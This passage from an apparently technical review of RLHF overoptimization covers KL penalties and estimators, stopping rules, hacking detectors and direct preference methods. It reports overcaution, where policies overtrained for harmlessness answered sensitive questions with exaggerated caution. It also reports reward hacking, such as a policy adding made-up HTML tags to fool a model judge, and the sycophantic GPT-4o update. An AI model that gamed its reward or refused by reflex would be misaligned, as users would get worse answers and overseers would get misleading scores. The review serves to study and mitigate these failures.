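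These side effects may explain why Gao and colleagues found higher proxy rewards in their penalized runs. In an unpenalized run, some of the KL divergence comes from sampling noise and side effects that earn no reward, and nothing reverses those changes. A KL penalty discourages them, so it should move the policy closer to the exact optimum, which has a higher proxy reward at the same KL. This explanation is an inference from the mathematics, and the 2022 experiment did not test it. A competing guess, from leogao, is that penalized runs find more exploits during their extra steps.

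### Estimating the KL term

The penalty itself can also differ from the one in the theory. Training code estimates KL divergence token by token from sampled responses, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that common ways of doing so produce the wrong gradient. They study two estimators. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the trained policy's. Then

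K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both have the correct average, because ρ averages to one over tokens drawn from the trained policy. Developers often prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

An estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the code puts it. In the reward, the estimate acts as a fixed score for the sampled response. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself. For K1, this derivative is ∇log π(y), and its average is

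Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

A K1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise but, on average, no restraint, however large β is.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
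| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

The two K3 results make sense when we consider a single token. In the loss, K3 raises the probability of tokens that the reference policy favours, so it still restrains the policy, though it follows the gradient of a different divergence. In the reward, the extra ρ term lowers the probability of these tokens and pushes the policy away from the reference. GRPO, a popular variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, puts K3 in the loss.

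Using K1 in the reward gave the best models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, it beat using K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. The reward came from checking answers against the correct ones, so the results are about stability and accuracy, not overoptimization of a learned reward model.

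Another estimator, K2, is half the squared log-ratio. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that using K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient on average, even though K2 itself is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, provided the responses come from the current policy. PPO usually makes several updates on each batch, so after the first update the responses no longer come from exactly the current policy. Shah and colleagues found that none of their four combinations stays unbiased in that situation.

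Gao and colleagues added their penalty to the reward, so the zero-gradient error cannot explain why their gold curves overlapped. In a replication that put K1 in the loss, however, the penalty would have no effect for a reason unrelated to reward models. Any report on whether a KL penalty helped needs to specify the estimator and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

### Signals for stopping

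The proxy reward is the easiest signal to monitor but the least useful for deciding when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking, warns that true reward may not level off when proxy reward does, and that quality may start to fall while the proxy is still rising. On the ideal path, this always happens if the gold reward has a peak. The review concludes that a stopping rule needs a protected source of evidence about quality, separate from the score used in training.

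A fixed KL budget needs no extra evidence during the run, but someone has to choose the budget. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO gives some guidance about mistakes. If a run stops at c times the distance d* of the peak, substituting into the curve shows that it keeps a fraction

c(1 − log c)

of the peak gold reward, whatever the values of a and b. A run that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence has c = 0.5 and keeps 85% of the peak. A run that goes to four times the ideal KL has c = 2 and keeps 61%. Stopping early is the cheaper error, so a cautious budget makes sense when the peak is uncertain. Because the peak depends on the reward model, a budget from one project may not suit the next.

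A second reward model can provide evidence about when to stop, at a lower cost than human evaluation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on the two halves, with up to 52 billion parameters each. They trained policies of seven sizes against the "train" model and scored them throughout with the "test" model, which was not used to train the policies. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later the test score was lower. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

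A gap between the two scores shows that the train model now scores the policy too highly, but the policy may still be improving. A developer who wants the best policy would stop when the test score peaks, which can be well after the gap opens. The method also trains each reward model on only half the data, which makes both weaker. Bai and colleagues caution that the experiment isn't conclusive because the two models may share errors, as gold and proxy models can.

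Bai and colleagues also used a very small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to winning 52.5% of comparisons. Their remark is consistent with the 2022 overoptimization experiment, but it is weak evidence on its own because they didn't report a comparison with and without the penalty.

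Human evaluation avoids the errors that reward models share with each other. Bai and colleagues saved snapshots of the policy during training and had crowdworkers compare them. They used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess. The models improved substantially, but their Elo ratings did not match the gains that the reward model predicted. The cost of these comparisons limits how many snapshots a team can test.

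A single stopping time may also not suit every kind of prompt. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advising therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Refusing was easy to learn, so the policies had overoptimized for harmlessness while probably still being underoptimized for helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have reduced the excess caution but left the policies even less optimized for helpfulness. A single β has the same limitation. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

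Evaluations can also miss the relevant failure. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert recounts how OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in A/B tests had preferred the new model. Expert testers had said that it "felt off", but no evaluation that could block the release measured sycophancy. Stopping at the peak of those benchmarks or user preferences would not have prevented the problem. Lambert also describes how the team behind the open model Olmo 3 passed over the checkpoints that did best on popular chat benchmarks judged by language models and released one with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores.

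Best-of-n sampling involves no training, but it also requires choosing how much to optimize, because a larger n means more optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) searches for the amount of selection at which the gold reward peaks. This search also requires a reward signal independent of the proxy.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derived a stopping rule that uses no gold scores during training but requires a bound on how wrong the proxy can be.

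Their setting is general reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward for each. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's average return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A reward function defines a direction in this space, and optimizing it means going as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope.

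The proxy and the true reward are two directions separated by an angle θ, which Karwowski and colleagues measure after discarding any differences that no policy could affect. Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy direction, and if θ is less than 90° the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward. Each later turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

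A two-dimensional sketch shows where the stopping rule comes from. Let the proxy direction point straight up and the true direction lean to the left of it by θ. The route climbs until it meets a sloping ceiling, then slides up and to the right at an angle φ above the horizontal. For each unit of distance along the ceiling,

the proxy reward gains sin φ and the true reward gains sin(φ − θ).

The true reward falls if φ is less than θ, or equivalently, if the proxy gains less than sin θ per unit of distance. A developer can check this second condition without seeing the true reward.

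Karwowski and colleagues prove the general version. A move from policy A to policy B could lower the true return, for some true reward within θ of the proxy, if and only if

(proxy return of B − proxy return of A) / (distance between their occupancy measures) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector).

The rule is to stop before the first update that meets this condition. If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does on the steepest route, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy along the run. If it does not, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents a fall in true return. If the true angle is larger than the assumed θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

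They tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random systems of up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at different angles to it. They varied the amount of optimization by changing how much randomness the policy had to keep. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, but never did so when they used the stopping rule with the correct θ.

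However, the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The sketch shows why it gave up so much. The rule is designed for the case where the true direction leans left, but the true direction might lean right, and then sliding along the ceiling would gain sin(φ + θ) per unit of distance. With θ = 45° and φ = 30°, stopping avoids a possible loss of 0.26 per unit of distance and forgoes a possible gain of 0.97. Karwowski and colleagues found that the rule gave up less reward when θ was small, and they recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

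Applying the rule to a language model would require estimating θ and the distances between occupancy measures over an enormous set of texts. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the method and amount of data used to learn the reward. The angle also ignores the reference policy. If whole responses count as actions, the occupancy measure in the three-response example is the list of probabilities, and the proxy and gold rewards are 131° apart because they disagree strongly about C. The steepest route in this geometry would immediately shift probability to C and lower the gold reward. Mirror ascent raised the gold reward at first because it changes probabilities in proportion to their current size, and C started at 0.01. A useful bound for language models would have to weight the proxy's errors by how likely the policy is to encounter them.

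### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors look for symptoms of overoptimization and need no bound on the proxy's error. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that compresses each response into a small internal representation, meant to keep only what matters to human preferences. They then measure how far each new response lies from the supervised model's responses in this space. They use Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for ordinary responses varying more in some directions than in others. A response counts as an outlier if a normal distribution would produce a distance that large less than 1% of the time. A rising share of outliers is the signal to stop.

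Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 judged to be reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in an ordinary reward model, so using the detector requires adopting their kind of reward model. The detector is also less independent than a held-out test, because it relies on the same reward model that scores the responses. It could also flag an unusually good response as reward hacking, since that response could be an outlier too.

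*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The system evaluates each RLHF job at regular intervals on a measure not used in training, stops the job after two consecutive declines and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations, it stopped 99% of the overoptimizing jobs, and 98% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs, compared with 64.5% when every job was stopped at a fixed point. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss detected only 38% of the overoptimizing jobs, because the loss levels off at a similar time in healthy and overoptimizing jobs.

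These figures come from synthetic training curves. Zhang and colleagues programmed 60% of the RLHF jobs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, and the rest to keep improving with some noise. A rule that looks for declines should do well on such curves. But real evaluations may have several peaks or miss the decline.

The simulations provide better evidence about the effects of evaluating too rarely. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, a job that shows two declines in a row has already run for 30% of its planned length past its best checkpoint. Because that checkpoint is saved, only computing time is wasted. With evaluations every 30%, the rule usually stopped training so late that it saved less than 1% of the planned computation, compared with 24% when evaluations came every 5%.

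## Later tests of KL penalties

Gao and colleagues observed their overlapping gold curves with one algorithm, mostly default settings and a single size of proxy reward model. Later researchers have varied all three, but most compared a penalized run with an unpenalized run of the same length. The penalized run can do better in that comparison even if the penalty is no better than early stopping.

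### Penalties judged by people

Early papers gave reasons for using a KL penalty besides errors in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy exploring instead of settling on one kind of summary, and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue a text in a particular style. Their labellers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the continuation coherent and on topic. In such a design, unlimited training could ruin the text even if the reward model were perfectly accurate about style.

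In the experiment with human judges, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at different values of β. These policies ended at very different distances from the supervised model, one at a KL divergence of about 250 nats. But they didn't include an unpenalized run stopped at matching distances, so the experiment can't show whether such a run would have done better or worse.

Further tests showed that the reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, an error that a policy could exploit. When labellers' small edits made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies did write longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced their win rate against the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. A KL penalty cannot single out this kind of drift,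 because it penalizes changes in probability whether the policy uses them to add important facts or just to add words.

### Noisy labels and reward-model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues reproduced the gold-model experiments with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Most PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps.

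With noisy labels and a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization took a penalty of β = 0.2, which greatly reduced the final gold reward. The single proxy reached its best final gold reward at β = 0.01. Preventing any decline can therefore require a stronger penalty than the one that produces the best policy. On the invented curve from the 2022 experiment, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a penalty that stops the policy at 1 nat prevents any fall but leaves the gold reward at 1.00, whereas a policy that goes past the peak and settles at 20.1 nats still has 1.12.

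Coste and colleagues' main proposal was to change the reward. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and combined their scores in one of three ways:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models score one response at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score another at 1.2. The first response has the higher average, 1.4, because one model greatly overrates it. But its lowest score is 0.9, and its variance is 0.64, so its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1.08. The second response gets 1.2 under both the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards, so it ranks higher under both.

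Without a KL penalty, these two rewards reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. On the ideal path, β only determines how far the policy moves, while changing the proxy reward changes the path itself. An ensemble can therefore raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, which a KL penalty alone could not do on the ideal path.

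The variance between the five models' scores suggests that this is what happened. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the average score, but only by about 20% when it optimized the uncertainty-weighted score. The policy trained on the average was probably moving towards responses that some of the models overrated. But an ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its members share, and members trained on the same data from the same pretrained model are likely to share some.

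Coste and colleagues compared final scores after a fixed number of steps and did not stop the unpenalized runs early, so their results on the KL penalty apply to training without early stopping. They also measured drift with K2, a biased estimator of KL, so their KL values are not directly comparable with those from other experiments.

### Constraints in place of a fixed penalty

Early stopping becomes harder when the reward has several parts, because the parts may stop tracking quality at different times. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), using GPT-2, an early language model, and a dataset of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.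 As a proxy for true quality, they used an average of other automatic measures of lexical quality and diversity.

The researchers first located the "proxy points", the values of the two rewards beyond which the evaluation score fell. The best point for the two rewards together differed from the points they found by optimizing each reward separately, because the rewards were correlated. They then trained the policy to reach those values without going past them. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while hitting both targets:

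minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[r₁(y)] = θ₁ and E[r₂(y)] = θ₂.

Each reward gets a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that training adjusts continually. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

The exact solution shows when this method can do more than early stopping. With weights μ₁ and μ₂, it is

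π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(μ₁r₁(y) + μ₂r₂(y)) / Z.

With one reward, the constrained method follows the same path as an ordinary run, and the constraint only sets the stopping point. With two rewards, an ordinary run fixes the ratio of their weights in advance, so early stopping can reach only policies with that ratio, while the constrained method finds the ratio as well as the stopping point.

Over five random seeds, two constrained methods scored higher than PPO with an adaptive KL penalty, even though PPO had the same number of preliminary runs for tuning its reward weights. The best constrained method was also more stable when Moskovitz and colleagues tripled the training time. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and finding the right targets, like choosing a stopping point, requires measuring true quality. Because the experiment changed the reward weights along with the treatment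 of KL, it supports constraints on several rewards but provides little evidence on whether an ordinary KL penalty beats early stopping.

### An early-stopped comparison from 2026

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that question because they applied early stopping to every method. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model, both supplied the preference labels for the reward models and judged the results, so it served as a gold standard.

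The researchers compared four kinds of training: no regularization, a KL penalty, a KL penalty with reference resets, and gradient regularization without a KL penalty. Reference resets periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Gradient regularization penalizes how steeply the reward changes with the model's parameters. The researchers tuned the strength of each method at each size.

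The table shows how often GPT-4.1-Nano preferred a model's response to the dataset's reference response. A score of 50% would mean that the judge preferred the two equally often.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
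| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat unregularized training by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 percentage points. The researchers stopped every run based on its win rate during training, so unlimited training can't explain these gaps. At 0.5B, the unregularized run was no better than the supervised model, even with early stopping.

If the gold curves had overlapped in this experiment and the researchers had measured them often enough, the best unregularized checkpoint should have matched the best penalized one. But the researchers didn't compare these runs at equal KL divergence, and there are at least two ways to reconcile the results with the 2022 finding.

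The two studies used different algorithms, and an overlap under one doesn't imply an overlap under the other. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which restrains each update even when β is zero. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, which amounts to REINFORCE and has no comparable restraint, so the KL penalty may have had more to correct.

Early stopping can also miss the peak. Suppose an unpenalized run follows the gold curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, with the distance d growing in proportion to the number of steps, and peaks at step 20. If the first evaluation comes at step 50, d is 2.5 times its value at the peak, and the gold reward has fallen to 21% of its peak. A penalty slows the drift, so the same evaluation schedule is more likely to catch a good checkpoint. The penalty would therefore be useful even if gold reward followed the same curve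 in d with and without it.

### What gradient regularization and resets change

Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient. If J is the average proxy reward, training maximizes

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength. A narrow peak in the proxy reward has steep sides, so the extra term steers training towards broader peaks.

The argument that broad peaks are safer has three steps. On a broad peak, small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its average proxy reward. Under certain assumptions, the policy will then rarely produce two similar responses with very different proxy scores. Such pairs are a sign of error in the proxy if true quality changes only gradually between similar responses.

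Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound for the last step. Consider pairs of responses so similar that their true rewards differ by at most m, but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than m. If two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair with probability p, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · [σ(K) − σ(m)]² · p.

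With m = 0.5, K = 2 and p = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. The bound falls proportionally as these pairs become rarer.

The proof that broad peaks make such pairs rare assumes actions that vary continuously, but text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious measure of distance. The argument also applies only to abrupt errors. If a reward model adds a little reward for every extra word, its error is gradual, so gradient regularization might not stop a policy from exploiting it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a broad but incorrect peak, although they did not see this happen.

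In practice, the method computes the gradient twice on the same responses. Write g₁ for the gradient of the training loss at the current parameters and g₂ for the gradient after shifting the parameters by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001. The update then uses

g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

In one set of mathematics experiments, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

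With exact updates, n rounds of reference resets would only weaken the penalty from β to β/n. Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and compared it with a policy trained at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference. In theory, the two should match after five rounds. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

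Across four models on this task, the gold model's win rates against the reference summaries were as follows.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, the researchers also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the original policy. None of the fixed-reference penalties they tried matched the resets. Lowering β from round to round, so that the theoretical optimum was the same as with resets, helped but still did not match them. In 2025, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama had likewise found that moving the reference point improved PPO's summaries. These results are evidence that changing the KL penalty can raise the gold–KL frontier. However, they compare moving reference points with fixed ones, so they do not show whether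 a fixed penalty beats no penalty at equal KL.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to flatter peaks. In each round, the gradient grew just after the reset, then shrank once the proxy reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model's error on the policy's responses also fell. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, which fits this account, but they needed many more training steps. Resets did not consistently beat the ordinary penalty in the AlpacaFarm experiments, so the size of the benefit depends on the task.

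### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems. This weakens one reason for the KL penalty, since such a check remains valid however far the policy moves from its starting point. The penalty also holds back learning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it from training on such problems in 2025, and recent work has generally done the same to let models move further from where they started. The Kimi K2 team kept it for stability.

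The 2025 project ProRL reset the reference policy whenever the reward stagnated. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the aim was to stop the KL term from growing until it outweighed the reward. If resetting helped only in this way, a smaller KL coefficient β should work equally well, but it did not in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments.

They measured the effect of the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. In one, a program checked the answer, and in the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test questions after training.

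| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model judge, 0.5B | Model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program checked the answers, the penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When the model judge checked them, the penalty prevented a collapse in accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Without the penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which fooled the judge. Its true accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising, so early stopping would have recovered some of the loss. The researchers did not tune β, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm where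 the program checked the answers.

Even the program's reward was an imperfect proxy. It gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting, so a wrong answer in the right format could earn more than half the available reward. Without regularization, the small policy concentrated on formatting. A related problem appeared on MATH, a harder dataset. On the hardest fifth of its questions, unregularized training raised accuracy from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it reached 16.2%. The comparison did not include a run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether one would have prevented the small decline.

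Image generators face a similar problem when their reward comes from a program that checks only one feature of the picture. In *GARDO* (2025), He, Ye and colleagues trained an image model to render text legibly. After 600 steps without a KL penalty, text accuracy had risen from 0.58 to 0.92, but the average score from HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences, had fallen from 9.70 to 8.32. With a penalty of β = 0.01, the preference score after 600 steps was 9.89, but text accuracy had reached only 0.86. Because the penalized run had improved text accuracy less, stopping an unpenalized run earlier might have produced similar scores.

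The method that He and colleagues propose applies the KL penalty only to images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do, about a tenth of each batch. It also resets the reference policy and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest. The method reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and a preference score of 9.75. Without the credit for diversity, the figures were 0.91 and 9.22, so selective penalties and resets account for only part of the improvement over unpenalized training.

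### Why the results differ

A KL penalty can look far more valuable than it is when the baseline is an unregularized policy that has already collapsed. The largest gain measured here, 53.6 points with the model judge, comes from a comparison at the end of training. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, where the unregularized runs could stop early, the gain was between 4.1 and 8.6 points. The tasks are too different for the choice of baseline to explain the whole gap.

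The AlpacaFarm results also depend on tuning, especially for the largest model. Ackermann and colleagues tried five values of β at 0.5B and 1.5B, but at 3B they tried only two, along with one strength of gradient regularization. The 6.4-point lead of gradient regularization over the KL penalty at 3B therefore comes from a very small search. They also used a different learning rate for each method, chosen on the 1.5B model. They put the KL term in the loss, where neither of the two most common estimators has the correct gradient. With a better implementation, the penalty might have scored higher.

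The reward model's accuracy may matter more than the choice of method. With a 1.5B-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, including supervised training and the reward model. The KL penalty's win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a much wider range than the gap between methods in any one repetition. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Its advantage over both KL methods was clearest with weaker reward models, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

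The mathematics results also suggest that regularization is most useful when the reward is poor. The KL penalty helped when the policy could fool the judge, but was useless or harmful when a program checked the answers. A reader of leogao's post had predicted the opposite, but that prediction was about gold reward at equal KL, whereas the mathematics experiments compared policies at the end of training. A better judge can also partly replace regularization. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularization with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached the same accuracy as unregularized training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the two runs took 84 and 88 minutes respectively.

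## Overoptimization in direct preference methods

Direct preference methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so there is no learned score to exploit. Policies trained this way still overoptimize in experiments. Their output improves at first, then gets worse as they drift from the reference policy. The losses contain the penalty coefficient β but apply it only to a fixed list of responses, whereas PPO measures drift on the policy's own output.

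### Three losses without a reward model

The derivation of DPO starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel. Write y_w for the preferred response in a comparison, y_l for the rejected one, and

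Δ = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

for the margin between them. The reward difference is then βΔ, and the predicted chance that a person prefers y_w is σ(βΔ). DPO adjusts the policy to minimize the average of −log σ(βΔ) over the comparisons. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with β times the policy's own log-ratio as an implicit reward.

β therefore stays in the loss, where it sets how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. A 73% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so it requires a margin of 1/β. With β = 0.5 the margin is 2 nats, and the probability of y_w relative to y_l rises about sevenfold. With β = 0.1 the margin is 10 nats, and the relative probability rises 22,000-fold. Setting β to zero would make the loss log 2 for every policy, leaving nothing to learn. The unpenalized baseline of the 2022 experiment therefore has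 no counterpart in DPO.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, with a weight proportional to σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for y_w minus that for y_l. The weight is largest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

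Two other methods, IPO and SLiC, apply different losses to the same margin.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Margin that minimizes it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | None; the loss keeps falling as Δ grows |
| IPO | (βΔ − 1)² | Exactly 1/β |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | Anything from 1/β upwards |

The original version of SLiC, in *SLiC-HF* (2023), instead kept the policy near its starting point with an extra term that rewards imitating supervised responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that later work added the reference policy to the margin.

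In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO because DPO's KL regularisation weakens when preferences are nearly unanimous. If the data always favour one response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Small samples are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response and the dataset contains three people's judgments, all three agree about half the time.

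IPO instead has a finite target. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and every label favours the same one. IPO with β = 2 gives the preferred response a probability of 62%, whereas DPO pushes that probability towards 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF overfits less because reward models underfit unanimous preferences and so never assign infinite rewards. They mention early stopping as another way to limit overfitting.

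*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits changes in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, but not changes in either probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can also reach zero IPO loss while ranking a pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, the target margin relative to the reference policy is 10 nats. If the reference policy makes the rejected response e¹⁵ times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero loss still makes it e⁵, or about 150, times as likely.

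### Win rates rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested all three losses on summaries of Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 comparisons, using seven values of β. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of the gold reward.

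For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β, which drifted furthest from the reference policy, reached their highest win rate after about 25% of the epoch, and it then fell while KL divergence kept rising. Repeated training on the same comparisons cannot explain this decline, because it began before most of them had been used even once.

Overoptimization depended on both the loss and the size of the model. The 1-billion-parameter policy drifted much further than the larger ones at the same β and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally kept KL lower than DPO and SLiC did, and the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference when PPO trained the policy against a separate reward model. In a direct method the policy also supplies the implicit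 reward, so a larger policy may help for the same reason a larger reward model does.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with the 2022 curve, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d. The measurements are also fairly noisy. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

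Each curve passes through results from runs with different β, which suggests that β mainly determined how far along the curve a run went, as in the 2022 experiment. However, the study did not test whether runs with different β had the same win rate at equal KL.

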